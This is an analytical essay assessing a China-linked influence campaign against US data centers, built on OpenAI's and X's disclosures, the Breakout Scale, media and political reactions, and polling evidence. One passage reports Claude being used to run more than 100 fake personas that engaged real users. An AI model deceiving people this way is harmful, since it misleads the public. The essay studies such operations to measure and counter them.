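Nine-emdash Line is the closest comparison for the data center campaign. It also came from China, posted mostly on X and relied on unsophisticated fake accounts. However, its operators staged some conversation. One of them generated criticism of Hong Kong democracy activists and then a reply praising them, which a second account posted. The 59 accounts in Linvill's data had no engagement, not even staged replies. Philstar, a Philippine news site, later found that part of Nine-emdash Line was still active on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts. A rating given on the day of a ban may therefore need to be revised later.

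Ratings can also fall. In October 2024 OpenAI put Stop News in Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators appeared to have exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. The material's presence there was therefore weak evidence that new communities had accepted it, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Two.

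Stop News also shows how much the middle categories of the scale depend on judgment. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI did not count this as breakout because it saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. But a test in Nimmo's essay is how many communities were exposed to the content, and a quarter of a million views is considerable exposure unless most came from bots. Another investigator could reasonably have chosen Category Three. The Burke Institute received that rating, apparently because of its Telegram channels, although most of its social media posts had few views.

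An operation with a small audience can rank in a higher category than one with a large audience. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The operation's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions. Fish Food supplied text to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. Trolling Stone still rated higher because regional Argentine outlets had apparently published some of its articles. No Bell also placed articles on African news sites, under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who does not seem to exist.

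This ordering makes sense if a news outlet gives an operation credibility as well as readers. It also means that a Category Four operation may have reached fewer people than a Category Three operation. The same caution applies to the ratings of the two data center and tariff clusters. They describe the route the content took, and a separate count is needed to determine how many people it reached.

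Fish Food offers the best clue to why the data center cartoons did not spread. Its main user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, and the accounts surely differed in other ways, but the texts came from the same batch, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain such a gap. The accounts that Linvill traced had no time to build a following, and nobody with an established audience shared their work.

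### Operations that do not need a crowd

Critics object that the scale suits operations seeking a mass audience. An operator who wants to befriend a hundred local activists or frighten one dissident may succeed completely and still get the lowest rating.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described an operation that fits the objection. A commercial service used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore real users' posts. No posts went viral, and the operator did not seem to be seeking that. The personas promoted moderate political views over a long period and engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts.

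This service would rate at least a Two on the scale because it used both X and Facebook, and perhaps a Three if its replies reached several communities on each. Neither rating would show whether anyone had come to trust the personas. Anthropic's figure doesn't show this either, because it counts the real accounts that the bots approached, whether or not those accounts responded.

Anthropic called for new frameworks centered on "relationship building and community integration", to be used alongside the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, responds to that call. It accepts the scale for operations that seek virality and proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI systems, operators' integration into communities, and information contained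 in AI models. Such information matters if, for example, a chatbot has absorbed an operation's claims and repeats them to users who never see a fake account.

Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) instead revised the impact-risk index that the research group EU DisinfoLab introduced in 2022. They made modest additions to account for generative AI and coordination across platforms, standardized the data and added an automated calculator. They wanted to keep the index simple enough for researchers to use.

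The Data Center Bandwagon team's harassment of dissidents, messages to a YouTuber and plan for Facebook all test the objection.

#### The dissidents

An insult aimed at Teacher Li reaches its whole intended audience if he sees it, yet it would count on the scale as an unsuccessful post on one platform. A better measure would be whether he received a stream of abuse, and whether he or people around him began to post less.

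OpenAI has in effect accepted this in its own work. Its February report described "cyber special operations", a much larger Chinese program of covert influence and harassment. The description was based on status reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit. According to one of these, a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI gave the program no category and instead discussed its effects on the targets.

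Those effects were potentially serious. The user's reports referred to dissidents who had lost followers, become less active or given up. They also described a campaign of false complaints to get X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, a critic of the Communist Party. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had sent such complaints, but it found that X had restricted the account and that searches turned up several impostors using his name and picture. Both his account and Teacher Li's were still active at the end of November 2025.

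There is no comparable evidence for Data Center Bandwagon. ChatGPT refused to write the inflammatory attacks on Li, and OpenAI did not report that he or the other targets had changed their behavior. The low rating does not measure whether the harassment worked.

#### The YouTuber

The messages would not register on the scale until the YouTuber responded. If the YouTuber had a major following and broadcast the operators' talking points, the operation could jump straight to Category Five. The scale can therefore measure this tactic once it succeeds, but it can't provide advance warning.

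A successful video would still be hard to classify. The fake immigrants wanted the former Chinese police officer to talk about American failures in his own words. Viewers would have heard a real person's opinions on his own channel, perhaps without a single sentence written by the operators. Under the strict rule that investigators should follow the operation's own content, the video would not count as breakout, even though the operators would have got what they wanted.

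Only the YouTuber could provide evidence that the messages had any influence. The relevant facts are whether the messages arrived, whether the YouTuber read them, and whether the YouTuber had already planned to cover the subject. A video that appeared a week later would prove little by itself, since critics of either country have plenty of reasons to discuss both.

#### The Facebook plan

A Facebook account of the kind the team planned might post about cooking and the news for months. An investigator who found it at that stage would see no breakout, and quite possibly no political content. OpenAI did not publish any of the measurements that would be useful here: how long the accounts survived, how many real people accepted them into groups or answered their comments, and how many saw the advertisements.

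The scale doesn't cover plans, because nobody has seen any content yet. That seems right for a measure of spread, but it leaves out the value of preparation. OpenAI made this point about the Burke Institute, whose website combined copied academic articles with a home-made "sovereignty index" that was flattering to Russia. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three, but thought the infrastructure mattered more than the audience so far, because the operators could have expanded it later.

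Secondary Infektion spent years in Category Two before its leak of trade documents reached a British election campaign. Investigators could attribute the leak to the operation because they had recorded its peculiarities while it had almost no readers. Nimmo concluded from this case that persistent operations deserve detailed study even when they are failing. The Facebook plan is a good reason to study the data center team in the same way, though a document written for a client is much weaker evidence of ability than a working network would be.

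### Speed and public evidence

None of this refutes the scale as Nimmo presented it. Brookings described it as a way to assess an operation without measuring changes in its targets' behavior. Nimmo wrote that it was not designed to measure actual impact on a society, which would take much larger data sets and analysis after the event. He expected investigators to work with incomplete evidence and to change a rating when they learned more, as OpenAI did with Stop News.

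The alternatives require evidence that is harder to get. An outside researcher can see that a newspaper has embedded a tweet, but usually can't see a private message, a conversation with a chatbot or the membership of a closed Facebook group. A framework built on such evidence could describe the harassment of Teacher Li far better, but often only the platform, the AI company or the target could apply it. The Breakout Scale lets people without special access compare a Chinese cartoon on X with a Russian article in a Ghanaian newspaper, but it leaves out most of what happens in private.

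This limitation is acceptable for the data center posts, which were public cartoons and comments with hashtags and could influence the debate only if people read them. A low category is useful evidence about the influence of such posts. It is much weaker evidence about the same team's messages to individuals, and a single rating for the whole cluster would hide that difference.

Nimmo also meant the categories to help investigators decide what to do first. An operation in Category One or Two may be worth watching quietly until investigators are confident who runs it, while one in Category Five or Six is more likely to need immediate exposure. For Category Three, he suggested that investigators might tell the platforms before the public, because careless news coverage could give the operators the wider audience they had failed to find.

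## Publicity after exposure: when the report travels further than the posts

Nimmo's worry about careless publicity applies here, because far more people probably heard of the data center posts from the companies that exposed them than from the accounts that posted them. X's announcement of 27 August, which included screenshots of several posts, had 3.2 million views by the time TNW wrote about it. The accounts Linvill traced had no engagement.

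Nobody outside X has view counts for the original posts, so an exact comparison is impossible. If each of the 90 posts Linvill found had 100 views, which is generous for new accounts without followers, they would have had 9,000 views in total. X's announcement had 3.2 million, about 355 times as many. That figure counts views rather than people, and many who scrolled past the announcement probably never looked at the screenshots, but the gap is still very large.

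Anyone who came across a cartoon in January saw what looked like an American complaining about electricity bills, while people who saw it in August also learned that X suspected a Chinese bot farm. Fox Business printed the title of one comic strip, "DATA CENTERS GET SUBSIDIZED WHILE WE FOOT THE BILL!", and probably gave it more readers than it had on X. But those readers saw it without the disguise that was supposed to make it persuasive. Some may have agreed with it anyway, since many Americans were saying much the same thing.

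### The headlines in June and August

On 5 June, before either disclosure, Axios ran the headline "China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim". Five days later it covered OpenAI's report and said near the top that the campaigns "don't appear to have been effective". After X's announcement, Axios ran the headline "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage", which stated the claim as fact without attributing it to anyone.

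The evidence had not become stronger in the meantime. X had given a number of accounts, but not how many people saw their posts. Axios wrote in August that Chinese propaganda appeared to have "infiltrated American circles", yet further down it called organic opposition to data centers "very real", whatever role foreign campaigns might play. It also mentioned that real people were coming to local council meetings in large numbers, and that the campaigns OpenAI found had failed to catch on. The full article gave a fairly good account of the matter, but its headline claimed more than the article supported.

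Other outlets varied as much. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) began by reporting only that the accounts "have sought to stir up" opposition, which describes what the operators attempted. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* did better, since its full headline added that the operation "achieved basically nothing". In August, Berrien wrote in the Daily Wire article *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* that the bots had pushed "viral claims", although X had not said that anything went viral.

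### What politicians cited

American officials and investors were blaming foreigners for opposition to data centers before OpenAI published its report. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to NPR. The same month Kevin O'Leary, an investor who is developing a data center in Utah, made a similar claim in a video, using a graphic from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* identified a report by the institute as a key source of such claims. The institute's report deals mainly with the funding of American nonprofits and with Chinese state media, not with fake accounts on X.

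On 4 June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI director, Kash Patel, and the co-chairs of the president's science council. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* reported that they wrote of "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI and asked for a briefing by 18 June. According to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, they pointed to funding relationships, overlapping messaging and what they saw as ideological alignment between foreign-linked actors and American advocacy groups. OpenAI's report can't have prompted the letter, because it came out six days after the letter was sent.

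When asked that same day, President Trump rejected the claim that China was behind the opposition to data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026).

Senator Tom Cotton sent his letter on 10 June, the day OpenAI published its findings, but he did not mention OpenAI, ChatGPT or fake accounts. Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate a "network of foreign actors" led by the Chinese Communist Party. He cited only two sources, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report and a 2023 New York Times article about Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits. He also acknowledged that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs, which he wanted Congress to address.

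Two days later, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that the report would probably fuel Republican claims of foreign meddling. It did so on 21 July, when six members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked groups in the AI debate. In their first footnote, they cited OpenAI's report to support a sentence about "the extent to which foreign-linked entities may be shaping these debates". They left out OpenAI's finding that the posts had not meaningfully spread, although it is direct evidence of how far the campaign reached.

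OpenAI's report still played only a small part in the letter. The three areas the members singled out for scrutiny (state media, nonprofit networks and foreign-connected funding) all come from the Bitcoin Policy Institute. The members asked the department to check whether organizations were disclosing foreign money and whether any should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to declare it. They could have made all of these requests without the footnote to OpenAI.

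X's announcement had a quicker and more obvious political use. The same day, Representative Anna Paulina Luna cited the 200,000-account bot farm and wrote that the country's divisions were "largely manufactured by foreign countries like China", according to Benzinga's *Anna Paulina Luna Says China Is 'Manufacturing' US Political Divisions* (2026). Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, welcomed the announcement as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta, who quoted her, replied that Twitter and outside researchers had exposed networks this way for years, usually with far more data.

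President Trump's position had also changed. On 31 August he wrote that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards'*. That claim about who benefits can be true even if China did nothing. On 14 September he went further, writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China.

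The same week, the Justice Department warned citizens and noncitizens that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution, according to Klippenstein (2026) in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*. Klippenstein thought the warning was aimed at opponents of data centers, but the department named no particular protests, so the connection rests on the timing. Trump also didn't mention OpenAI's or X's findings in any of the posts Klippenstein quoted. The disclosures may have made such accusations easier to believe, but the record doesn't show that the disclosures caused them.

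### Whether the coverage counts as breakout

On a literal reading of the Breakout Scale, this attention could raise the operations from Category One into Categories Four to Six, which cover mainstream media, prominent individuals and, in Brookings' summary, "a policy response or some other form of concrete action". National outlets described the cartoons and printed their slogans. A member of Congress spread the news of the bot farm, and six others cited OpenAI's report when they asked for a federal investigation. None of this would have happened without the operations. Readers can also remember a cartoon's slogan even when they know where the cartoon came from.

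The opposite reading depends on what the journalists and politicians were repeating. In Nimmo's examples, such as the Los Angeles Times article and Jeremy Corbyn's leaked documents, the amplifiers passed on an operation's content without knowing where it came from. Fox Business, by contrast, showed its readers a cartoon because X had called it fake. Luna used the operation to argue against foreign interference, which its operators are unlikely to have wanted, and did not repeat the complaint about electricity bills.

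The second reading is much better suited to the scale's purpose, which is to compare operations. If exposure itself counted as breakout, publishing a report would change the operation's rating. Axios described the cartoon of Trump with his mallet in some detail on 10 June, so Tech and Tariffs would have moved from Category One to Category Four the same day OpenAI rated it. Ratings would then depend heavily on how well known the investigator was. An identical network exposed by a small university team might stay in Category One because no newspaper covered it.

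For the same reason, the July letter is not a Category Six event. In Nimmo's example, Pakistan's government reacted to an event that a covert operation had staged, whereas the six House members reacted to a company's account of an operation and relied mostly on allegations about other organizations.

Coverage of an exposure could still lead to real breakout, though nobody has reported an example from this case. Someone might crop a cartoon out of X's screenshots and post it without the label, or a newspaper might find the story about stolen ChatGPT data in OpenAI's report and repeat it as true. Investigators should count either as breakout, because the content would be circulating again without its origin identified.

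### Perception hacking

Some operators want people to overestimate them. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Facebook's head of security policy, Gleicher (2020), called this "perception hacking" and defined it as "an attempt to weaponize uncertainty to sow distrust and division". He argued that as it became harder for networks to stay hidden long enough to build an audience, operators began to exploit the public's expectation that interference was everywhere.

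Gleicher gave two examples of operators advertising their own power. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Russian actors falsely claimed to have a large presence on American social media and control over the outcome. In October 2020, Iranian operators emailed people unsubstantiated claims that they had hacked US voting systems, and tried to spread the claim through a Facebook account. Gleicher warned that "overstating the importance of these campaigns is exactly what these malicious actors want".

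Nothing published about the two Chinese clusters suggests that their operators sought publicity from being exposed. Both groups hid their locations. According to OpenAI, the data center team's work reports discussed separating different accounts' activity so that Facebook would not detect the coordination. Neither group appears to have boasted about its influence, publicly or through a leak.

The false stories about ChatGPT data come closest to Gleicher's Iranian example, because they also described a breach that apparently never happened. But the accounts posed as victims, whereas the Iranians claimed to have carried out a breach. Anyone who believed the stories would have trusted OpenAI less, but would not have come to see China as powerful.

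An operation can also benefit from exaggeration it did not encourage. A contractor paid for results could show a client the August headlines as proof of success, though OpenAI reported no such case. It is less clear whether the Chinese government would benefit. An exaggerated idea of its reach would help if it wanted Americans to distrust one another, but could backfire if it wanted fewer data centers, because officials who believe China is behind the opposition have a reason to ignore it.

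### Whether to publish

OpenAI wrote in the report that it was publishing the findings to help industry, governments, civil society and the public identify and disrupt such operations. It also promoted the findings at a livestreamed talk, *Inside OpenAI's Investigation into Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Debates*.

Warning other platforms is a better reason to share evidence than to publish it, because companies can exchange account names and technical data privately. X seems to have acted without any public warning. Linvill thought X had probably suspended the data center accounts soon after they posted in January, and OpenAI noted that X had apparently suspended a group of the Tech and Tariffs accounts independently. But DiResta pointed out that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement, and that platforms would once have talked to each other about such a network.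 Where companies no longer share this information privately, a public report may be the only warning another platform gets.

Some of the details are also useful to the public. A YouTuber who receives several admiring messages from immigrants asking for a video about the same guest can now consider that one person may have written them. People who run local Facebook groups can watch for new members who post about daily life for months and then begin to support one another's political comments. DiResta also argued that failed operations are worth disrupting because an inauthentic network that survives can build legitimacy.

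Publishing OpenAI's report also helped the skeptics. Claims of Chinese involvement were already circulating in May, with few checkable figures. The report gave journalists a specific operation to cite and a finding that it had not spread, and WIRED quoted that finding in June. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) linked to the same report as evidence of "ineffective bot farms". Without the report, the public would have had the accusations without one of the best pieces of evidence against the larger ones.

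The argument against publishing is that exaggerated accounts of the findings hurt real opponents of data centers. Masley complained that many people were sharing reports of foreign involvement as "smoking gun" evidence of a significant Chinese impact. DiResta saw politicians inflate 200 accounts within a larger network into 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition, and compared this to the mistake some on the left made about "Russian bots" after 2016. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that Big Tech hoped to change the conversation with a new message about a Chinese "psyop". On 28 August, an interviewer asked Texas governor Greg Abbott whether China was driving concerns about data centers, and he had to explain that he had listened to his own constituents.

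These drawbacks are real, but they count more against X's announcement than against OpenAI's report. OpenAI described tactics that others could look for and said the posts had gained little attention. X published little more than a number and some screenshots, seven months after the posts appeared, so other platforms and outside researchers could not do much with the information, and the public had to guess at the network's reach.

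Platforms can supply that missing figure. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* used platform-level data to measure how many people saw such networks' content, which outsiders usually have to estimate from followers or mentions. As the title indicates, the number is sometimes large, so platform data can reveal wide reach as well as limited reach. X could have reported how many posts the 200 accounts wrote, how many views came from outside the bot farm, how many views the most successful post received, and when it suspended the accounts.

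Outside analysis can also be quick. Researchers published their findings on the six midterm networks on 1 November 2022, six days after Twitter gave them the data. Elon Musk, who had bought the company during those six days, reposted his trust and safety chief's recommendation of the analysis.

Reach figures would make exaggeration harder, though they would not prevent all of it. Berrien could hardly have called the claims viral if X had stated that most of the posts had no likes. But OpenAI reported low engagement in June, and Bloomberg still used "fuel" in its headline. Reach figures also make omissions easy to catch. The July letter leaves out OpenAI's statement that it saw "no evidence of meaningful breakout", but anyone who follows the letter's first footnote will find it.

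## Effect: whether the posts changed the American debate

Nobody can directly observe the effect of an influence operation, because it depends on what would have happened without the operation, which researchers call the counterfactual. A cartoon's effect on one reader, for example, is the difference between the reader's current view of data centers and the view they would hold if the cartoon had never appeared.

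Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) set a stricter test in *Maps Without Destinations?*, counting an operation as influential only if it changed behavior from what it would have been without the operation. That would rule out most opinion polls, which are nearly all the evidence about the American public in this case. But the test is still useful because local permit decisions affect data centers more than poll answers do.

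Engagement does not measure effect. A man fighting a data center may repost a cartoon because he already agrees with it, while his neighbor may read it and change her mind without liking or sharing it. Breakout has the same weakness, because content can spread widely without persuading anyone.

### From few readers to no effect

People who call the data center campaign a failure usually argue that the posts changed nothing because hardly anyone saw them. That conclusion follows if five premises hold.

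1. The known posts are most of what the operators published about data centers.
2. Few real people saw them.
3. Those few did not include anyone with unusual influence, such as a reporter or a county commissioner.
4. One post changes the minds of only a small share of its readers.
5. The operators had no other route to the public.

Nobody has shown that the known posts are most of the posts, but the conclusion can hold even if many are missing. Suppose that all 200 accounts in X's announcement posted three times, and that each post had 100 views, every one from a different American adult. The posts would have reached 60,000 people, or about 0.02% of some 270 million adults. If all of them had switched from supporting data centers to opposing them, national opposition would have risen by 0.02 percentage points. With ten times as many posts, it would have risen by 0.2 points, still too little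 for an ordinary poll to detect. The estimate would be far too low only if the operators ran something on a much larger scale, such as the Facebook advertisements they planned.

The evidence for few views is good but indirect, because Linvill had counts of reactions and not of views.

A small audience could still matter if it included someone influential. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin trace this idea to Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz, who found in the 1940s and 1950s that messages often reach the public through trusted intermediaries. If a reporter had reprinted a cartoon, investigators could have found it, but no investigator has reported such a case. They could not have detected a commissioner who saw a cartoon and never mentioned it. But the posts linked to local news stories about a public auction, so she would probably have learned the same facts anyway, and the effect would again be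 close to zero.

The operators had other routes, including messages to a YouTuber and insults aimed at dissidents, and low reach on X does not show that those failed. Exposure gave them another route when six members of Congress cited OpenAI's report, which they could not have done if the posts had never existed. The operation therefore changed the debate in a literal sense, but the change was to the argument about China, and no one has shown that it changed what Americans think of data centers.

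### What earlier operations did to their readers

The best evidence on how much such posts persuade people comes from the Russian campaign of 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023) linked repeated surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. In the last month before the election, the average respondent was exposed to about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans were exposed the most. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

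Bail and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result for late 2017. They tracked 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users for a month and used Twitter's own data to identify those who had interacted with the Russian accounts. They found no substantial effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behavior. The users who interacted with the accounts tended to be very interested in politics and to have like-minded networks, so their views may have been unlikely to change much.

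Neither study assigned exposure at random, and neither could rule out a small effect. Experiments on ordinary campaigning show more directly how people would have voted without the campaign's contact, because researchers randomly select which voters it contacts. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such field experiments in 2018. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in American general elections was close to zero, as Langlois-Berthelot and Janin note.

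The Russian accounts had a large audience and no detectable effect on it, which makes it very unlikely that a campaign with almost no audience had more effect. The studies are a poorer guide to how easily the data center cartoons could have persuaded a reader. By the autumn of 2016, most voters knew which party they belonged to and what they thought of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Many Americans had no settled opinion of data centers in January 2026, and the issue did not divide the parties cleanly. Kalla and Broockman found persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. A cartoon about capacity prices may well have been more persuasive per reader than a Russian tweet about Clinton, but almost nobody saw the cartoons.

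### A study that could detect an effect

To estimate the effect on national opinion, a researcher would need two numbers:

change in opposition = share of adults who saw a post × average change among those who saw one

A survey experiment could estimate how much seeing one of the cartoons changes people's opinions on average. Researchers would show the cartoon to a random half of the respondents and an unrelated picture to the rest, then ask everyone about a data center in their area. The second group's answers would approximate what the first group would have said without seeing the cartoon. Researchers could survey both groups again some weeks later to see whether any change lasted.

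Such a study is feasible. The University of Virginia has collected more than 7,300 responses about data centers since June 2026, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.3 percentage points between them, at the usual 5% significance threshold and assuming that opinion is fairly evenly divided.

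Only X has the records of which accounts loaded a post, so only X could supply the share of adults who saw it. A generous guess is that the 90 posts Linvill traced received 9,000 views in total. If each view came from a different adult, one American adult in 30,000 saw a post. A 3.3-point rise in opposition among those people would raise national opposition by about 0.0001 points. Even if every viewer had switched from support to opposition, the national rise would be 0.003 points, and a study would need roughly 3.5 billion people in each group to detect it.

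X could instead survey the viewers, along with similar users who had not seen the posts. If a tenth of the 9,000 viewers accepted, and the comparison group was as large, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 6.6 percentage points or more between the groups. It would also require data on what these people thought before January. If Linvill is right that no real humans saw the posts, there would be no viewers to survey.

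Comparing regions would not isolate the cartoons' effect. The cartoons described rising capacity prices in PJM's auction, and people in PJM's 13 states faced those prices themselves. If opposition rose faster there than elsewhere, the prices would explain the difference much better than the cartoons would.

### What the polls found

Opposition to data centers rose steeply in the year the posts appeared. The news outlet Heatmap has asked registered voters the same question about a data center near their homes four times. Opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 71% in May 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports 51% in February and 75% in August.

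Other pollsters found very different levels of opposition. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that 71% opposed local construction in Gallup's March poll, which found only 53% opposed to a local nuclear power plant. At about the same time, a University of Pennsylvania survey found 49% opposed to new data centers in their area. Opposition had risen to 61% by the summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Interviews for the second Pennsylvania survey ran from 16 June to 19 July, although Axios and TNW dated it to early August.

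A Harvard/MIT poll from November 2025 found that supporters outnumbered opponents by 40% to 32%, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). A month later, Clark and Halsey (2026) of the California Institute of Technology found that more than 60% of registered voters opposed local AI data centers. The advisory firm Milltown Partners still found supporters slightly ahead as late as June, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In August, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, and the consulting firm Public First found 46% opposed and 26% in support, the lowest support among ten kinds of local development, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026). That poll took place in the same week as Heatmap's,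 which produced the 75% figure, according to the dates in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

The last column of the table leaves out people who took neither side.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Registered voters | Near home | 42% | 43% | 49% |
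| Harvard/MIT | November 2025 | 1,000 people | In your area, alongside three other kinds of facility | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Clark and Halsey | December 2025 | 2,000 registered voters | Local AI data centers | Over 60% | n/a | n/a |
| Pennsylvania | February–March 2026 | Adults | In your area, with a neutral option | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March 2026 | Adults | In your area, to support AI | 71% | 27% | 72% |
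| Heatmap | May 2026 | Registered voters | Near home | 71% | 21% | 77% |
| Milltown | Published June 2026 | n/a | Near home | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Pennsylvania | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | In your area, with a neutral option | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| ITIF and Public First | 8–12 August 2026 | 2,007 adults | In your community, among ten kinds of project | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Heatmap | 8–13 August 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | Near home | 75% | n/a | n/a |

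The gap between the Gallup and Pennsylvania polls in March comes almost entirely from their answer choices. Gallup's respondents could favor or oppose, strongly or somewhat, while the Pennsylvania poll also offered "neither", which many chose. Among people who took a side, the two polls differ by only two points.

Mentioning AI in a survey question probably affects the answers too. ITIF found majority support for building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but lower support for those that train AI models. This may help explain why two YouGov surveys a month apart, for Harvard/MIT and for Clark and Halsey, gave such different results. The Harvard/MIT respondents also judged a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a warehouse, and considered jobs and growth as well as electricity prices. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*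 (2026) describes their answers as a trade-off between costs and benefits.

Some of the gap remains unexplained. In July another Public First poll, for Politico, found that 53% of Kamala Harris's voters and 33% of Trump's opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In the Pennsylvania poll, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were opposed, although the question did not put the data center that close. Public First's samples or answer options may produce less opposition than other pollsters'.

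A poll can therefore safely be compared only with earlier rounds of the same poll. Clark and Halsey had already found over 60% opposition in December, but comparing the 32% from November with Gallup's 71% from March would make opposition appear to more than double over a period that includes the month when the Chinese accounts were posting.

### Timing as a test

The posts that Linvill traced all date from January, and X probably suspended the accounts soon afterward. The first Pennsylvania survey ran in February and March, so its 49% already included any immediate effect of the posts. The 12-point rise, which represents about 30 million adults, happened between then and the summer. For the posts to have caused it, people would have had to see a cartoon in January, keep their opinion through March and change it months later, but the effect of campaign persuasion normally fades with time.

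Heatmap polled before and after January. Opposition rose by 9 points in the six months to February and by 20 points in the next three, so the faster increase came after the accounts had stopped.

The cartoons' message was not new either. In late August 2025, Embold Research's *Internal Energy Poll* (2025) found that 70% of 2,160 registered voters were extremely or very concerned about what Americans would pay for energy as more data centers were built. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects by the middle of that year, according to a figure that Masley cites.

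Opponents' stated reasons only partly match the cartoons. In an April Gallup poll, half of opponents cited resource use, with 18% each naming water and energy. About one in five cited economic costs, a category that includes higher utility bills. In the Harvard/MIT data, the expected effect on community quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices. This is weak evidence against the posts having had an effect, because American newspapers also wrote a great deal about bills, and their coverage evidently didn't make bills everyone's main concern.

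Timing can rule out a post as a cause of the rise in opposition only if the post's date is known. A Facebook campaign that ran through the spring would be consistent with the rise in Pennsylvania, though nobody has found one. The second Pennsylvania survey found more opposition than the first, even though it began six days after OpenAI published its report, when politicians and investors were already blaming China.

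### The case that China matters

The Bitcoin Policy Institute makes the fullest case for Chinese influence, and its case does not depend on fake accounts. Its first report, published on 18 May 2026, described three channels: Chinese state media, foreign donors, and the American nonprofits that Neville Roy Singham funds from Shanghai. A second report, in June, traced the activists' involvement in local campaigns. On 15 September the institute's head of research, Sam Lyman, testified before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026).

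China has a clear motive, since delays to American data centers would help it in a race both governments take seriously. Lyman told the subcommittee that Chinese state media warned Americans about energy costs while Beijing paid up to half the energy costs of AI data centers in China. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a research group, testified that Beijing "cannot simply command" an American activist or think tank and has to cultivate relationships instead. If he is right, the lack of any written order from Beijing is only weak evidence that it was not involved.

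Singham's network moved about $278 million into six American nonprofits from 2017 to 2023, according to Masley. He considers the network aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, even though he rejects most of the institute's argument.

Local organizing is the most convincing part of the case. A permit can depend on who turns up at a county meeting, so a few trained organizers may influence a decision that 200 accounts on X could not. The institute's second report linked 21 local campaigns in 14 states to the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party whose leaders overlap with the executives of Singham's nonprofits. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party trained residents to canvass, ran a petition that got 20,000 signatures, and turned out crowds large enough that the county executive paused permits. Masley accepts this as the one clear example, though he doubts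 that anyone knows how much the party changed the outcome.

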